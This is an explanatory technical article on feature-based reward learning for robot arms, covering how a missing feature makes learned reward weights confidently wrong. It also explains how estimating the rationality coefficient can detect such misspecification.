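# Detecting and repairing missing features in feature-based reward learning

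## How a reward is learned from a fixed list of features

Reward learning methods estimate what a person wants a machine to do from that person's behaviour, such as how they perform the task themselves, when they interfere with the machine, or which of two results they choose. The methods produce a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour of the machine a score. The machine then plans behaviour that scores highly. Researchers have applied these methods to driving, helicopter acrobatics and robot arms that handle household objects close to people.

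In feature-based reward learning, a designer lists in advance the measurable features that might matter, and the algorithm learns only how much weight to give each one. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built their method on this division in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The approach is still in use, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also models the reward as a weighted sum of features. Its weakness is that the list may be incomplete. If the list omits something the person cares about, called a *missing feature*, the algorithm still returns a set of weights.

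### The cup, the table and the laptop

Much of the research on missing features uses a version of the same household scene. A robot arm takes a cup of coffee from a shelf and carries it across a table with a laptop on it, while a person sits nearby. The person may want the robot to keep the cup upright so that nothing spills, close to the table so that the cup doesn't break if dropped, or away from the laptop or their own body.

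A *state* s describes the scene at one instant: the angles of the arm's joints, the positions of the cup and the other objects. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states from the start of the task to its end. A *feature* is a function that turns a state, or a whole trajectory, into one number. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave their robot three:

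- Φ_speed(τ) = Σ (‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ / Δt)²
- Φ_table(τ) = Σ ‖xₜ − x_table‖
- Φ_laptop(τ) = Σ max(0, L − ‖xₜ − x_laptop‖)

Here xₜ is the position at time step t, Δt is the length of a step, and L is the radius of a zone around the laptop. The laptop feature stays at zero while the cup is outside the zone, and grows with how deep the cup goes into the zone and how long it stays there.

A *weight* is the number that fixes how much a feature counts, and in which direction. With the weights collected in a vector θ and the feature totals in a vector Φ(τ), the *linear reward* of a trajectory is

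R(τ) = θᵀΦ(τ) = θ_speed Φ_speed(τ) + θ_table Φ_table(τ) + θ_laptop Φ_laptop(τ).

Higher is better, so someone who wants the cup away from the laptop has a negative weight on the laptop feature, and someone who does not mind has a weight of zero. (Bobu and colleagues write the same sum as a cost to keep low, which reverses every sign.)

### What the person provides

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined *inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful because people can often demonstrate what they cannot specify. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, the curb, pedestrians and the choice of lane. Both could drive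 competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights.

The classic input is a *demonstration*, in which the person guides the robot's arm through the whole task by hand or by remote control. In a *correction*, the robot performs the task and the person pushes the arm when it goes wrong. In a *comparison*, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all three as choices from different sets of options.

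| Input | What the person chooses | What the person could have chosen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | one full trajectory | any other trajectory the arm could follow |
| Correction | one push at one moment | any other push, each standing for a changed trajectory |
| Comparison | one of two trajectories on show | the other one |

A comparison is easy to give, but each answer carries only a single bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out. If both trajectories pass the laptop at the same distance, the answer gives no information about the laptop. A demonstration rules out more candidate rewards, because the person has implicitly turned down every other path. But nobody observes the set of rejected paths, so the designer has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

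### From choices to weights

People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a model of how reward and choice hang together. The usual one is the *Boltzmann model*, under which a person picks a behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θᵀΦ(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(β θᵀΦ(τ′)),

where the sum runs over all the options (an integral, for continuous motion). The number β sets how consistent the person is. If trajectory A scores one point more than trajectory B, a person choosing between the two picks A with probability 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 5. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option.

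For a comparison, the formula reduces to a function of the difference Φ(A) − Φ(B), the form used in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024). Only the product of β and θ matters, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Bobu and colleagues (2020) therefore fix the length of θ at one, so that β can be interpreted on its own. Many methods fix β at 1 instead; later methods estimate it from the data.

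Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model from the assumption that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of the distributions that satisfy this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about which choices the person favours. A wider margin gives a smaller β. The derivation is a reason to use the model when one knows little else about the person, but it is hardly evidence that people choose this way.

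Given the model, Bayes' rule turns observed behaviour D into a belief about the weights:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ, β) P(θ) / ∫ P(D | θ′, β) P(θ′) dθ′.

P(θ) is the prior belief about the weights θ. Observing the person's behaviour shifts probability toward weightings that make that behaviour likely. Suppose the person demonstrates a path that swings wide around the laptop. If the laptop weight were zero, shorter paths would have scored higher, so the demonstration shifts probability toward strongly negative laptop weights, which make the wide path a good choice.

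Computing the whole belief is expensive, and many systems look only for the single θ that makes the demonstrations most likely. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard method. They were dealing with an ambiguity: many weightings, including all zeros, make a given demonstration optimal. Their answer is to choose the distribution over trajectories that reproduces the demonstrated feature totals and otherwise prefers no trajectory to any other. This turns out to be the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The log-probability of a demonstration is its reward minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Differentiating with respect to θ, and averaging over n demonstrations, gives

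gradient = (1/n) Σᵢ Φ(τᵢ) − E_θ[Φ(τ)],

the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. If the demonstrations have an average laptop total of 0.2 and the current weights lead to an average of 1.5, the gradient for that feature is −1.3. The laptop weight moves down, and planned paths move away from the laptop. Learning stops when the two sets of totals agree.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a predictor that always chose the route with the shortest expected travel time.

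### From a push to a change of weights

A correction poses an extra difficulty. The person touches the arm at one place for a moment, whereas the reward scores whole trajectories. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, bridge the gap by estimating the trajectory that the person had in mind:

τ_corrected = τ_planned + μA⁻¹u.

The vector u holds the push at the moment of contact and zeros everywhere else, μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A ties each point of the path to its neighbours. The new path keeps the same start and end, shifts the touched point in the direction of the push, and bends smoothly in between. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that without the ties between neighbours, only the touched point would move.

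The learner then compares the feature totals of the two paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(τ_corrected) − Φ(τ_planned)).

This rule follows from the Boltzmann model after some simplification. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the sum over all alternatives by considering only those near the planned path. The part of the log-probability that depends on θ is then θᵀ(Φ(τ_corrected) − Φ(τ_planned)). They add a Gaussian prior with variance α, which penalises weights far from the initial guess, and maximising the sum of the two terms gives the update above. A larger step size α therefore means that the designer is less confident in the initial guess.

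Suppose the planned path has a table total of 4.0, and the person presses the arm down into a path with a total of 3.1. With α = 0.1, the table weight falls by 0.09. Greater height above the table now gives a lower reward, so the robot replans the rest of the task lower down. Because the push changes the reward and not just the path, it also affects parts of the task where the person never touched the arm. For example, a push away from one obstacle also moves the later part of the path away from the next obstacle.

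However, a real push can also change features that the person did not mean to change. If the same push moves the cup sideways into the laptop zone and raises the laptop total by 0.3, the laptop weight rises by 0.03 and the penalty for approaching the laptop shrinks. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They reduce it by updating only the weight of the feature that the person most probably meant to change.

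Bajcsy and colleagues tested the basic rule with ten participants, who had to get a real robot arm to hold the cup upright, carry it lower or keep it off the laptop. They compared an arm that learned from pushes with one that yielded to each push and then returned to its original path. With learning, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm came closer to the assigned behaviour. But in each task the robot's reward had just two features, speed and the one the participant had to correct. The experiment is good evidence for the rule when the list of features is right, and Bajcsy and colleagues state that they take the relevant features as given.

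### Why lists are short, and why none is complete

A short list needs little data. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At δ = 0.1, going from 3 features to 64 multiplies this number by about 37. The bound states how many demonstrations suffice, and in practice fewer may do, but the direction is what one would expect.

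*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) makes the same point less formally. In its example, a person demonstrates once how to keep a cup away from a laptop. A learner that can build any function of the raw state could conclude from this demonstration that the person likes curved paths or an upright cup. For this reason, deep inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a neural network to raw states without a list of features, needs large and varied sets of demonstrations.

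The weights are also readable. Ziebart and colleagues converted theirs into seconds and found that taxi drivers treated each additional road segment on a route, whatever its length, as equivalent to 1.4 extra seconds. An engineer can judge whether such a figure is sensible.

Designers no longer have to write every feature by hand. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, note that features may also be learned or come from a language model. None of these methods guarantees a complete list. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, attribute the problem to the difference between training and use. The designer anticipates some tasks, but other people then use the robot in their homes. One user may want coffee as fast as possible and accept a mess, while another wants nothing spilled. A household may also own fragile things when the robot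 has no feature for fragility. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, add that a representative set of features is hard to design even for a known task, and that a poor set yields a reward that does not fit the user's preferences.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of all rewards that the learner can represent, which for a linear reward means every weighting of the known features. *Misspecification* occurs when no reward in that space matches what the person wants. For example, a person may want the cup kept away from their body when the learner has only the three features above. Two paths with the same speed, table and laptop totals then receive the same reward under every θ, even if one of them passes right in front of the person's face. Replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function of these three totals does not help,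 because the totals are identical for both paths.

Strictly speaking, almost any finite list of features is misspecified, because people's preferences are more detailed than a few numbers can capture. How much this matters depends on how much of the reward the features leave out. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as the best weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term, and show that their algorithm's loss relative to the demonstrator is at most proportional to the leftover's largest value in any state. This bound is small if the list omits only a faint preference about the colour of the tray. But if it omits how close a cup of hot coffee is to someone's face, the leftover is large in the states that matter most, and the guarantee allows a correspondingly large loss.

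## How a missing feature produces wrong weights held with confidence

When a list of features omits something a person cares about, it still influences the person's choices, but the learner can explain those choices only with the features it has. If a known feature varied with the missing one while the person was giving input, the learner attributes the missing feature's influence to the known one. It then assigns a definite weight to a feature the person may not care about, and more input of the same kind increases its confidence in that weight.

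### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians know this effect from regression. Suppose an outcome depends on two variables, y = θ_x x + θ_z z + noise, and someone regresses y on x alone. With enough data, the coefficient on x approaches

θ_x + θ_z · Cov(x, z) / Var(x).

The fraction is the average rise in z per unit rise in x. So even if x has no effect of its own (θ_x = 0), it gets a non-zero coefficient whenever the omitted variable matters and is correlated with x. More data narrows the estimate around this sum, not around θ_x.

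Much the same happens with comparisons, because under the Boltzmann model a comparison is a logistic regression on the difference between two options' features. *Synthesis of clinical prediction models under different sets of covariates* describes the general case, in which the true model has log-odds Xα + Zβ and the fitted model omits Z and has log-odds Xγ. The omitted-variable bias is the difference between γ and the true parameters.

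Suppose the robot is carrying the coffee cup and the person sits right beside the laptop. The learner knows only one feature, x, the cup's distance from the laptop, so a positive weight means "keep away". But the person cares only about z, the cup's distance from their own body, which has a weight of 2 and is missing from the learner's features. In each comparison, x is higher by 1 for path A than for path B. Because the person sits beside the laptop, path A is usually farther from them too, with z higher by 1 in 80% of the pairs and lower by 1 in the other 20%.

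Write σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) for the Boltzmann probability of choosing an option that scores u points more, with β = 1. The person picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.881 when z moves with x, and σ(−2) = 0.119 when it moves against x. Overall they pick A in

0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 72.8%

of the pairs. The learner observes only that A has more x and that the person usually takes A. The gradient of its log-likelihood is Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(θ_x)), where yᵢ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. This is zero when σ(θ_x) equals the share of choices for A, so the fitted weight is ln(0.728 / 0.272) = 0.99. The correct weight is 0.

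After n pairs the standard error is 1 / √(n × 0.728 × 0.272), which is 0.07 for 1,000 pairs. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 1.13, and the correct value lies 14 standard errors away from the estimate. After 100,000 pairs the standard error is 0.007 and the estimate is still 0.99. The size of the mistake depends on how often the two features moved together:

| Pairs in which z moves with x | Choices for the high-x path | Fitted weight on x (correct weight: 0) |
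|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 57.6% | 0.31 |
| 80% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 100% | 88.1% | 2.00 |

Checking the fit on fresh comparisons does not reveal the problem. If the new pairs come from the same source, the model predicts that the person will pick A 72.8% of the time, which matches how often they do. A model that included z would predict the person's choice correctly in 88% of pairs, but the fit of a model without z doesn't show that this accuracy is possible.

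The wrong weight leads to bad choices when the relationship between distance from the laptop and distance from the person changes. Suppose the person moves to the opposite side of the table, so that every path farther from the laptop is now closer to them. The learner still predicts a 72.8% preference for the high-x path, but the person would pick it 11.9% of the time. Because the robot plans for the highest reward, it takes the high-x path every time, not 72.8% of the time, and the person loses 2 points each time relative to the other path. A robot that gave the laptop no weight would have chosen either path with equal chance, and the person would have lost 1 point on average. The loss grows if the planner can go further than the training pairs did. For example, gaining three units of distance from the laptop by coming three units closer to the person loses 6 points.

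Demonstrations can lead to the same error, because the maximum-entropy method matches the demonstrated feature totals. Someone who steers the cup away from their body also steers it away from the laptop beside them, and a learner with no feature for distance to the body can reproduce that only by penalising closeness to the laptop. Each physical correction can mislead a learner in the same way.

### Weights that shrink without any correlation

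In the example, z rises by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for each unit of x, so the regression formula would give a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The logistic fit gave 0.99 because leaving out a feature has a second effect, which occurs even if the missing feature is unrelated to the known ones.

Suppose now that the person puts a weight of 2 on each distance and that z varies independently of x. Path A again has one unit more of x in every pair, and it is equally likely to have one unit more or one unit less of z. When A has more z, the person picks it with probability σ(4) = 0.982. When A has less z, the two differences cancel and the probability is 0.5. The average is 0.741, so the fitted weight on x is ln(0.741 / 0.259) = 1.05, about half the correct value.

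The log-odds for the two kinds of pair are 4 and 0, which average to 2, the correct weight. But the learner cannot separate the two kinds, so it averages their probabilities first and then converts the result into log-odds. This makes the weight too low because no probability can exceed 1, so the pairs with a very strong preference raise the average probability by less than their log-odds would suggest.

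After 1,000 pairs the standard error of this estimate is again 0.07, so the correct value is 13 standard errors away. A learner with both features would estimate about 2, with a standard error of 0.17. The learner with the missing feature therefore reports the narrower interval. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain that this holds generally for logistic regression: without confounding, adding another predictor of the outcome never reduces the standard error. In their illustration from medical trials, a randomly assigned treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 for every patient, yet the odds ratio for all patients together is about 1.6. Expressed as weights, these are 2.30 and 0.47, and a larger sample does not remove the difference. *Effects of Omitting Non-confounding Predictors From General Relative-Risk Models for Binary Outcomes* reports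 the same combination of weaker estimates and greater precision for a wider family of models.

As Daniel and colleagues stress, the two numbers measure different things, and both are calculated correctly. A weight of 1.05 correctly describes how often this person takes the high-x path when z varies unseen, but it is wrong as a measure of how strongly they value x when everything else is equal, which is what a planner needs to make trade-offs.

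If the missing feature is independent of all the known ones, the known features' weights shrink by similar (not identical) factors. The planned path changes little because it depends on the ratios between the weights, but the person appears less consistent than they are, as if β were lower. The shrinkage matters more when the reward also includes a term from another source. For example, if a designer has added a fixed penalty for energy use, that penalty can outweigh the person's preference when the learned weight on the preference is half what it should be.

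The averaging also occurs with a more flexible reward function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed a learner that can give each option any score but lacks input about something that affects the choices, which they call hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, the fitted scores rank the options by *Borda count*, an option's average probability of being preferred to the others. Borda count measures how often people prefer an option but not how strongly they prefer it.

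Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Suppose, for illustration, that information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, is worth 9 points to 20% of users and wastes the attention of the other 80%, a loss of 1 point each. Including it gains 1 point per user on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If users had instead scored each answer numerically, least-squares regression would have recovered the average value.

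### Why a posterior over the weights does not help

A robot could keep a full probability distribution over θ and act cautiously while that distribution is wide. This is a good safeguard against having too little data, but when a feature is missing, the distribution becomes narrow anyway.

Take two candidate weightings θ₁ and θ₂ with equal prior probability. After n comparisons with outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, Bayes' rule gives

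P(θ₁ | D) / P(θ₂ | D) = Πᵢ P(yᵢ | θ₁) / P(yᵢ | θ₂).

The logarithm of this ratio grows in proportion to n, at a rate equal to the average difference between the two log-likelihoods. In the first example, the log-likelihood is higher for the wrong weight of 0.99 than for the correct weight of 0, by an average of 0.108 per pair. After 1,000 pairs, the expected logarithm of the ratio is 108, or odds of about 10⁴⁷ to one in favour of the wrong weight. A prior that favours zero delays this outcome slightly.

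The general rule is that, with independent inputs and a prior that does not exclude it, the posterior gathers around the θ that minimises

E[ log P_true(y) − log P(y | θ) ],

where the expectation is over the person's actual choices. This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that come from another distribution. If the hypothesis space contains the person's reward, the minimum is zero and the posterior finds it. If not, the minimum is above zero and the posterior settles around the least bad candidate, with a spread that still falls as 1/√n. The size of that minimum never enters the posterior. Suppose every candidate made the observed choices a thousand times less probable than before. The factor would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel.

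Bobu and colleagues make this criticism of several methods that track uncertainty, because these methods estimate which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is. The criticism applies directly to *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which updates a prior over rewards with each demonstration. It treats each demonstration in which the person avoids their own body as further evidence about the laptop weight.

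*Inverse reward design* treats the reward a designer wrote for certain training environments as evidence of what the designer really wants, assuming that this reward leads to good behaviour in those environments. Suppose the designer tested the robot in kitchens without people. If distance to people is on the feature list, any weight on it would have worked equally well there, so the posterior over that weight stays wide and the robot can be careful when it first meets a person. Without that feature, the posterior has no weight that could represent this uncertainty.

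Bobu and colleagues also discuss a method for learning from physical corrections that tracks the mean and covariance of the weights with a *Kalman filter*, a standard algorithm for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. The robot then avoids features whose weights are uncertain. In a standard Kalman filter, the amount by which a measurement reduces the covariance does not depend on the measured value, so a push that contradicts the current estimate reduces the uncertainty as much as a push that agrees with it.

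### An experiment with hidden features

The worked examples use weighted sums, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested a neural-network reward with some relevant features missing from its input. In one task, from a simulator for assistive robots, an arm has to bring a spoon with pieces of food to a person's mouth. The true reward, fixed in advance, combines the distance between spoon and mouth, the size of the arm's actions, how much food ends up in the mouth or on the floor, and comfort terms such as the force on the person and the food that hits them.

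No people gave preferences in this experiment. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy (a rule that selects the robot's action in each state) on the true reward, and degraded it by having it act at random some of the time, from never to always. They then labelled pairs of the resulting trajectories according to the true reward, fitted the neural network to these labels, and trained a new policy by reinforcement learning on the fitted reward. They compared three conditions:

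| Reward used to train the policy | Visibility of relevant features | Task success | True reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | all visible | 0.973 | 126.1 |
| Learned from preferences | some hidden, including the food | 0.040 | −120.8 |
| True reward | the same features hidden | 0.990 | 128.9 |

In the third condition, a policy with the same restricted view was trained on the true reward and did the feeding task almost perfectly. The robot could therefore do the task without sensing the food, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the restricted view.

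Tien and colleagues also computed how strongly each input affected the learned reward, to see where the influence of the hidden features had gone. The network gave too much weight to part of the vector from spoon to mouth, which does matter, and to one joint angle and two components of the arm's action, which have no bearing on the true reward. Some of the extra weight on the spoon's position also appeared with all features visible. In the training data, trajectories that brought the spoon to the mouth also tended to deliver food, since both came from the less degraded expert. The robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The estimated divergence between its behaviour and the behaviour in the training comparisons (a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 45.7 with hidden features and 4.7 without.

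The figures come from simulated preferences in a single task, and the baseline varies between runs. In another run with everything relevant visible and 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward classified 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly but led to success in only 60% of trials. The robot had learned to reduce the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so it moved the spoon past the face and behind the head. Complete information therefore does not guarantee a good reward, but the fall to 4% is far larger than this variation.

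Another task in the same study bears on whether a network can learn from the raw state instead of a feature list. The robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm, and the network received all the low-level quantities that define a scratch, such as the force and the current and previous contact positions. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward. More data and a larger network did not help, but performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single feature indicating whether a scratch had occurred. A feature can therefore be missing in practice even when the learner could compute it from its inputs.

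### How large the loss can be

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give a bound for linear rewards. Let θ* be the true weights over all relevant features, known and missing, scaled to length 1. The learner does not see the full feature vector φ(s) of a state but only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or mix them. Some changes v in the features are then invisible, because Av = 0. The *teaching risk* is the largest effect on the true reward that an invisible change of length 1 can have:

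ρ = max { θ*ᵀv : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }.

If A only drops features, the teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of θ* that belongs to the dropped features. For example, if the true weights are 0.6 on distance from the laptop and 0.8 on distance from the person, a robot with only the laptop feature has a teaching risk of 0.8.

Suppose the learner finds a policy whose expected feature totals, as far as it can see them, are within ε of the teacher's. Haug and colleagues prove that the two policies then differ in true reward by less than

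ε / s + ρD,

where D is the greatest distance between the full feature totals of any two policies, and s measures how strongly A compresses the changes it does let through (s = 1 if A only drops features). More demonstrations can reduce ε. They have no effect on ρD.

In a row of five cells, a missing feature can lead a learner to do the opposite of what the teacher demonstrated. The rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher demonstrates the best policy, which goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The mirror-image policy, which goes left and stays among the worst cells, visits the middle cell exactly as often, so the learner can match the demonstration perfectly and still end up with either policy. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse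 policy, moving between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, because the mirror image of that policy is less harmful. The usual advice to demonstrate the task as well as possible assumes that the learner has the right features.

Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever ρ is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent, provided that the achievable feature totals form a solid shape with a smooth boundary. A perfect demonstration then looks like a mistake under every θ the learner considers. A learner could in principle detect this, though the apparent mistake becomes small when ρ is small.

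In simulations on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, learners with a lower teaching risk (ρ) performed more consistently well. Many with a high risk also did well, so the bound is pessimistic on average. It accounts for the cases where a high-risk learner does badly, and the learner cannot tell whether it is in one. The proposed remedy is to add whichever available feature lowers ρ most, which worked consistently better than adding features at random. But calculating ρ requires the true weights, so only a teacher who already knows them can use this rule.

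A 2026 result deals with features that are on the list but that the learner measures badly. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a learner that must infer the hidden state of the world with an imperfect model, computes its features from that inference, and then fits weights to comparisons. With a suitable choice of one tuning constant, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in the weights has the form

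C₁ √(d/N) + C₂ √ε,

where d is the number of features, N the number of comparisons and ε the average error in the inferred state. More comparisons shrink only the first part. In simulations with five features and up to 50,000 comparisons, the error fell as N grew, and it was generally larger when the inferred state was less accurate. Since this is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that an error must remain, and it assumes that every relevant feature is on the list. For a feature that is absent altogether, the first worked example settles the matter, because its fitted weight stays at 0.99 for any N.

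Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study another kind of error, a wrong assumption about how a person's behaviour follows from their reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that for any behaviour model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, two rewards can be a distance close to 1 apart and still produce behaviour that differs by an arbitrarily small amount. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. A wrong value of β, by contrast, does not change the ranking of policies.

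Faint preferences illustrate why small changes can matter so much. Someone with a weight of 0.01 on a feature picks the option with more of it 50.25% of the time, and someone with a weight of −0.01 does so 49.75% of the time, so opposite preferences can produce almost the same behaviour. A missing feature with a very slight correlation could cause a shift of that size. This is only an analogy, because Skalse and Abate assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers. They prove their result on small changes for large sets of rewards, so a short feature list might avoid it, but they point out that restricting the set helps only if it still contains the true reward.

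### When a missing feature is harmless

A missing feature does no harm if the person is indifferent to it, or if the known features already capture everything about it that matters. The teaching risk is zero in both cases. Suppose a person cares equally about the cup's distance from their left hand and from their right hand, and the robot measures only the sum of the two. The robot cannot distinguish a path that is closer to the left hand from one that is closer to the right by the same amount, but the person has no preference between them either. If the person cares only about the right hand, the teaching risk rises to 0.71.

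Leaving out a feature is also harmless if it has the same value on every path the robot could take, however much the person cares about it. Someone may care a great deal about how much coffee is in the cup, but if no path spills any, the amount cancels out of Φ(A) − Φ(B), both when the person chooses and when the robot plans.

If the missing feature varies together with a known one, the known feature can stand in for it. In the first example, as long as the person stays beside the laptop, always taking the path farther from the laptop gains the person 1.2 points per choice on average, even though it is the wrong path one time in five. This works only while the correlation holds, and the correlation can break because the scene changes, as when the person moves to another chair, or because the planner searches for extreme values of the known feature and finds paths unlike any in the training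 data. The correlation makes the missing feature harder to detect.

A missing feature that is unrelated to the known ones leaves their weights in roughly the right proportions, but the omission can still cause harm, because the robot chooses paths without accounting for whether they pass someone's face.

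## Measuring whether any candidate reward explains a demonstration

A posterior over the weights θ only ranks candidate rewards against one another, so it doesn't show whether all of them fit badly. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate the Boltzmann model's β together with θ instead of treating it as a constant. If the person's behaviour is close to optimal under some weighting, β is high for that weighting. If the behaviour looks haphazard under every weighting, β is low throughout. Bobu argues in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* that the robot then probably has the wrong representation, which here means the wrong list of features.

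Researchers usually call β a rationality coefficient and take a low value as a sign that the person is careless or erratic. Bobu and colleagues instead call it *situational confidence*, because they think a low value indicates that the robot's model does not fit this person in this situation.

### Origin in predicting where people walk

The new reading of β comes from collision avoidance. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) considered a small quadcopter flying through a room where a person is walking, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. The robot models the person as taking the most direct route to a known goal. At every step it compares the person's movement with the model and updates a belief over about ten values of β. The predicted positions form a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high, but spread out in all directions when it is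 low, so the quadcopter leaves more room. Because a person may stop being predictable, the belief also drifts slowly back towards uniform, which gives older steps less influence.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to the person. The robot that estimated β also arrived sooner. In another setting, people visited two known goals and then an unknown one. All three robots kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, estimating β did not worsen performance.

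*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) starts from the same premise, that no predictive model is perfect. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach. Its method keeps a joint belief over β and each person's goal, and uses a graphics processor to update its predictions 125 times a second.

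A bad explanation of one demonstration affects everything a reward learner does afterwards, because the learner adopts the preferences it infers. By contrast, a quadcopter that only has to stay out of the way can respond to a bad prediction by leaving more room.

### The joint belief over weights and confidence

For each new demonstration τ, the learner updates a belief over pairs of θ and β:

b′(θ, β) = P(τ | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ_θ̄,β̄ P(τ | θ̄, β̄) b(θ̄, β̄),

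where P(τ | θ, β) is the Boltzmann probability of the demonstration. To see what β picks up, hold θ fixed and differentiate the log-probability with respect to β:

θᵀΦ(τ) − E_θ,β[θᵀΦ(τ′)].

This is the demonstration's reward minus the average reward the model predicts. The best-fitting β makes the two equal. At β = 0 the predicted average is the unweighted average over all the alternatives, and it rises as β grows. A demonstration that scores no better than the average alternative therefore gets a β of zero, and one that scores higher than every alternative gets the highest β considered.

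When β is near 0, the model gives every trajectory almost the same probability, whatever θ is, so the low-β candidates act as a "none of the above" option. If a demonstration is very improbable under every θ when β is high, the low-β candidates do not share that penalty, so it no longer cancels out of Bayes' rule.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot offers three paths and its only feature is the cup's distance from the laptop, which is 0, 1 and 2 on the three paths respectively. The weight θ is either +1 (prefers more distance) or −1 (prefers less), and β is either 0.1 or 3. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%.

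With θ = +1 and β = 3, the three paths have weights of e⁰ = 1, e³ = 20.1 and e⁶ = 403.4, so the person picks them with probabilities of 0.2%, 4.7% and 95.0%. With θ = +1 and β = 0.1, the probabilities are 30.1%, 33.2% and 36.7%. For θ = −1 the order is reversed. Multiplying by the prior and normalising gives the following beliefs:

| Values chosen | θ = +1, β = 3 | θ = +1, β = 0.1 | θ = −1, β = 0.1 | θ = −1, β = 3 |
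|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.6% | 22.7% | 18.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6.2% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| 1, then 1 | 1.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| 2, then 0, then 2 | 2.8% | 53.4% | 43.8% | under 0.1% |

Choosing the path with value 2 supports θ = +1 with high confidence. The middle path is not the best under either weight, but someone might pick it because it is the only path that stays clear of their face, and the robot does not measure distance to the face. That choice leaves θ at 50/50 and puts 88% of the belief on low β. A second middle choice raises the belief in low β to 98%.

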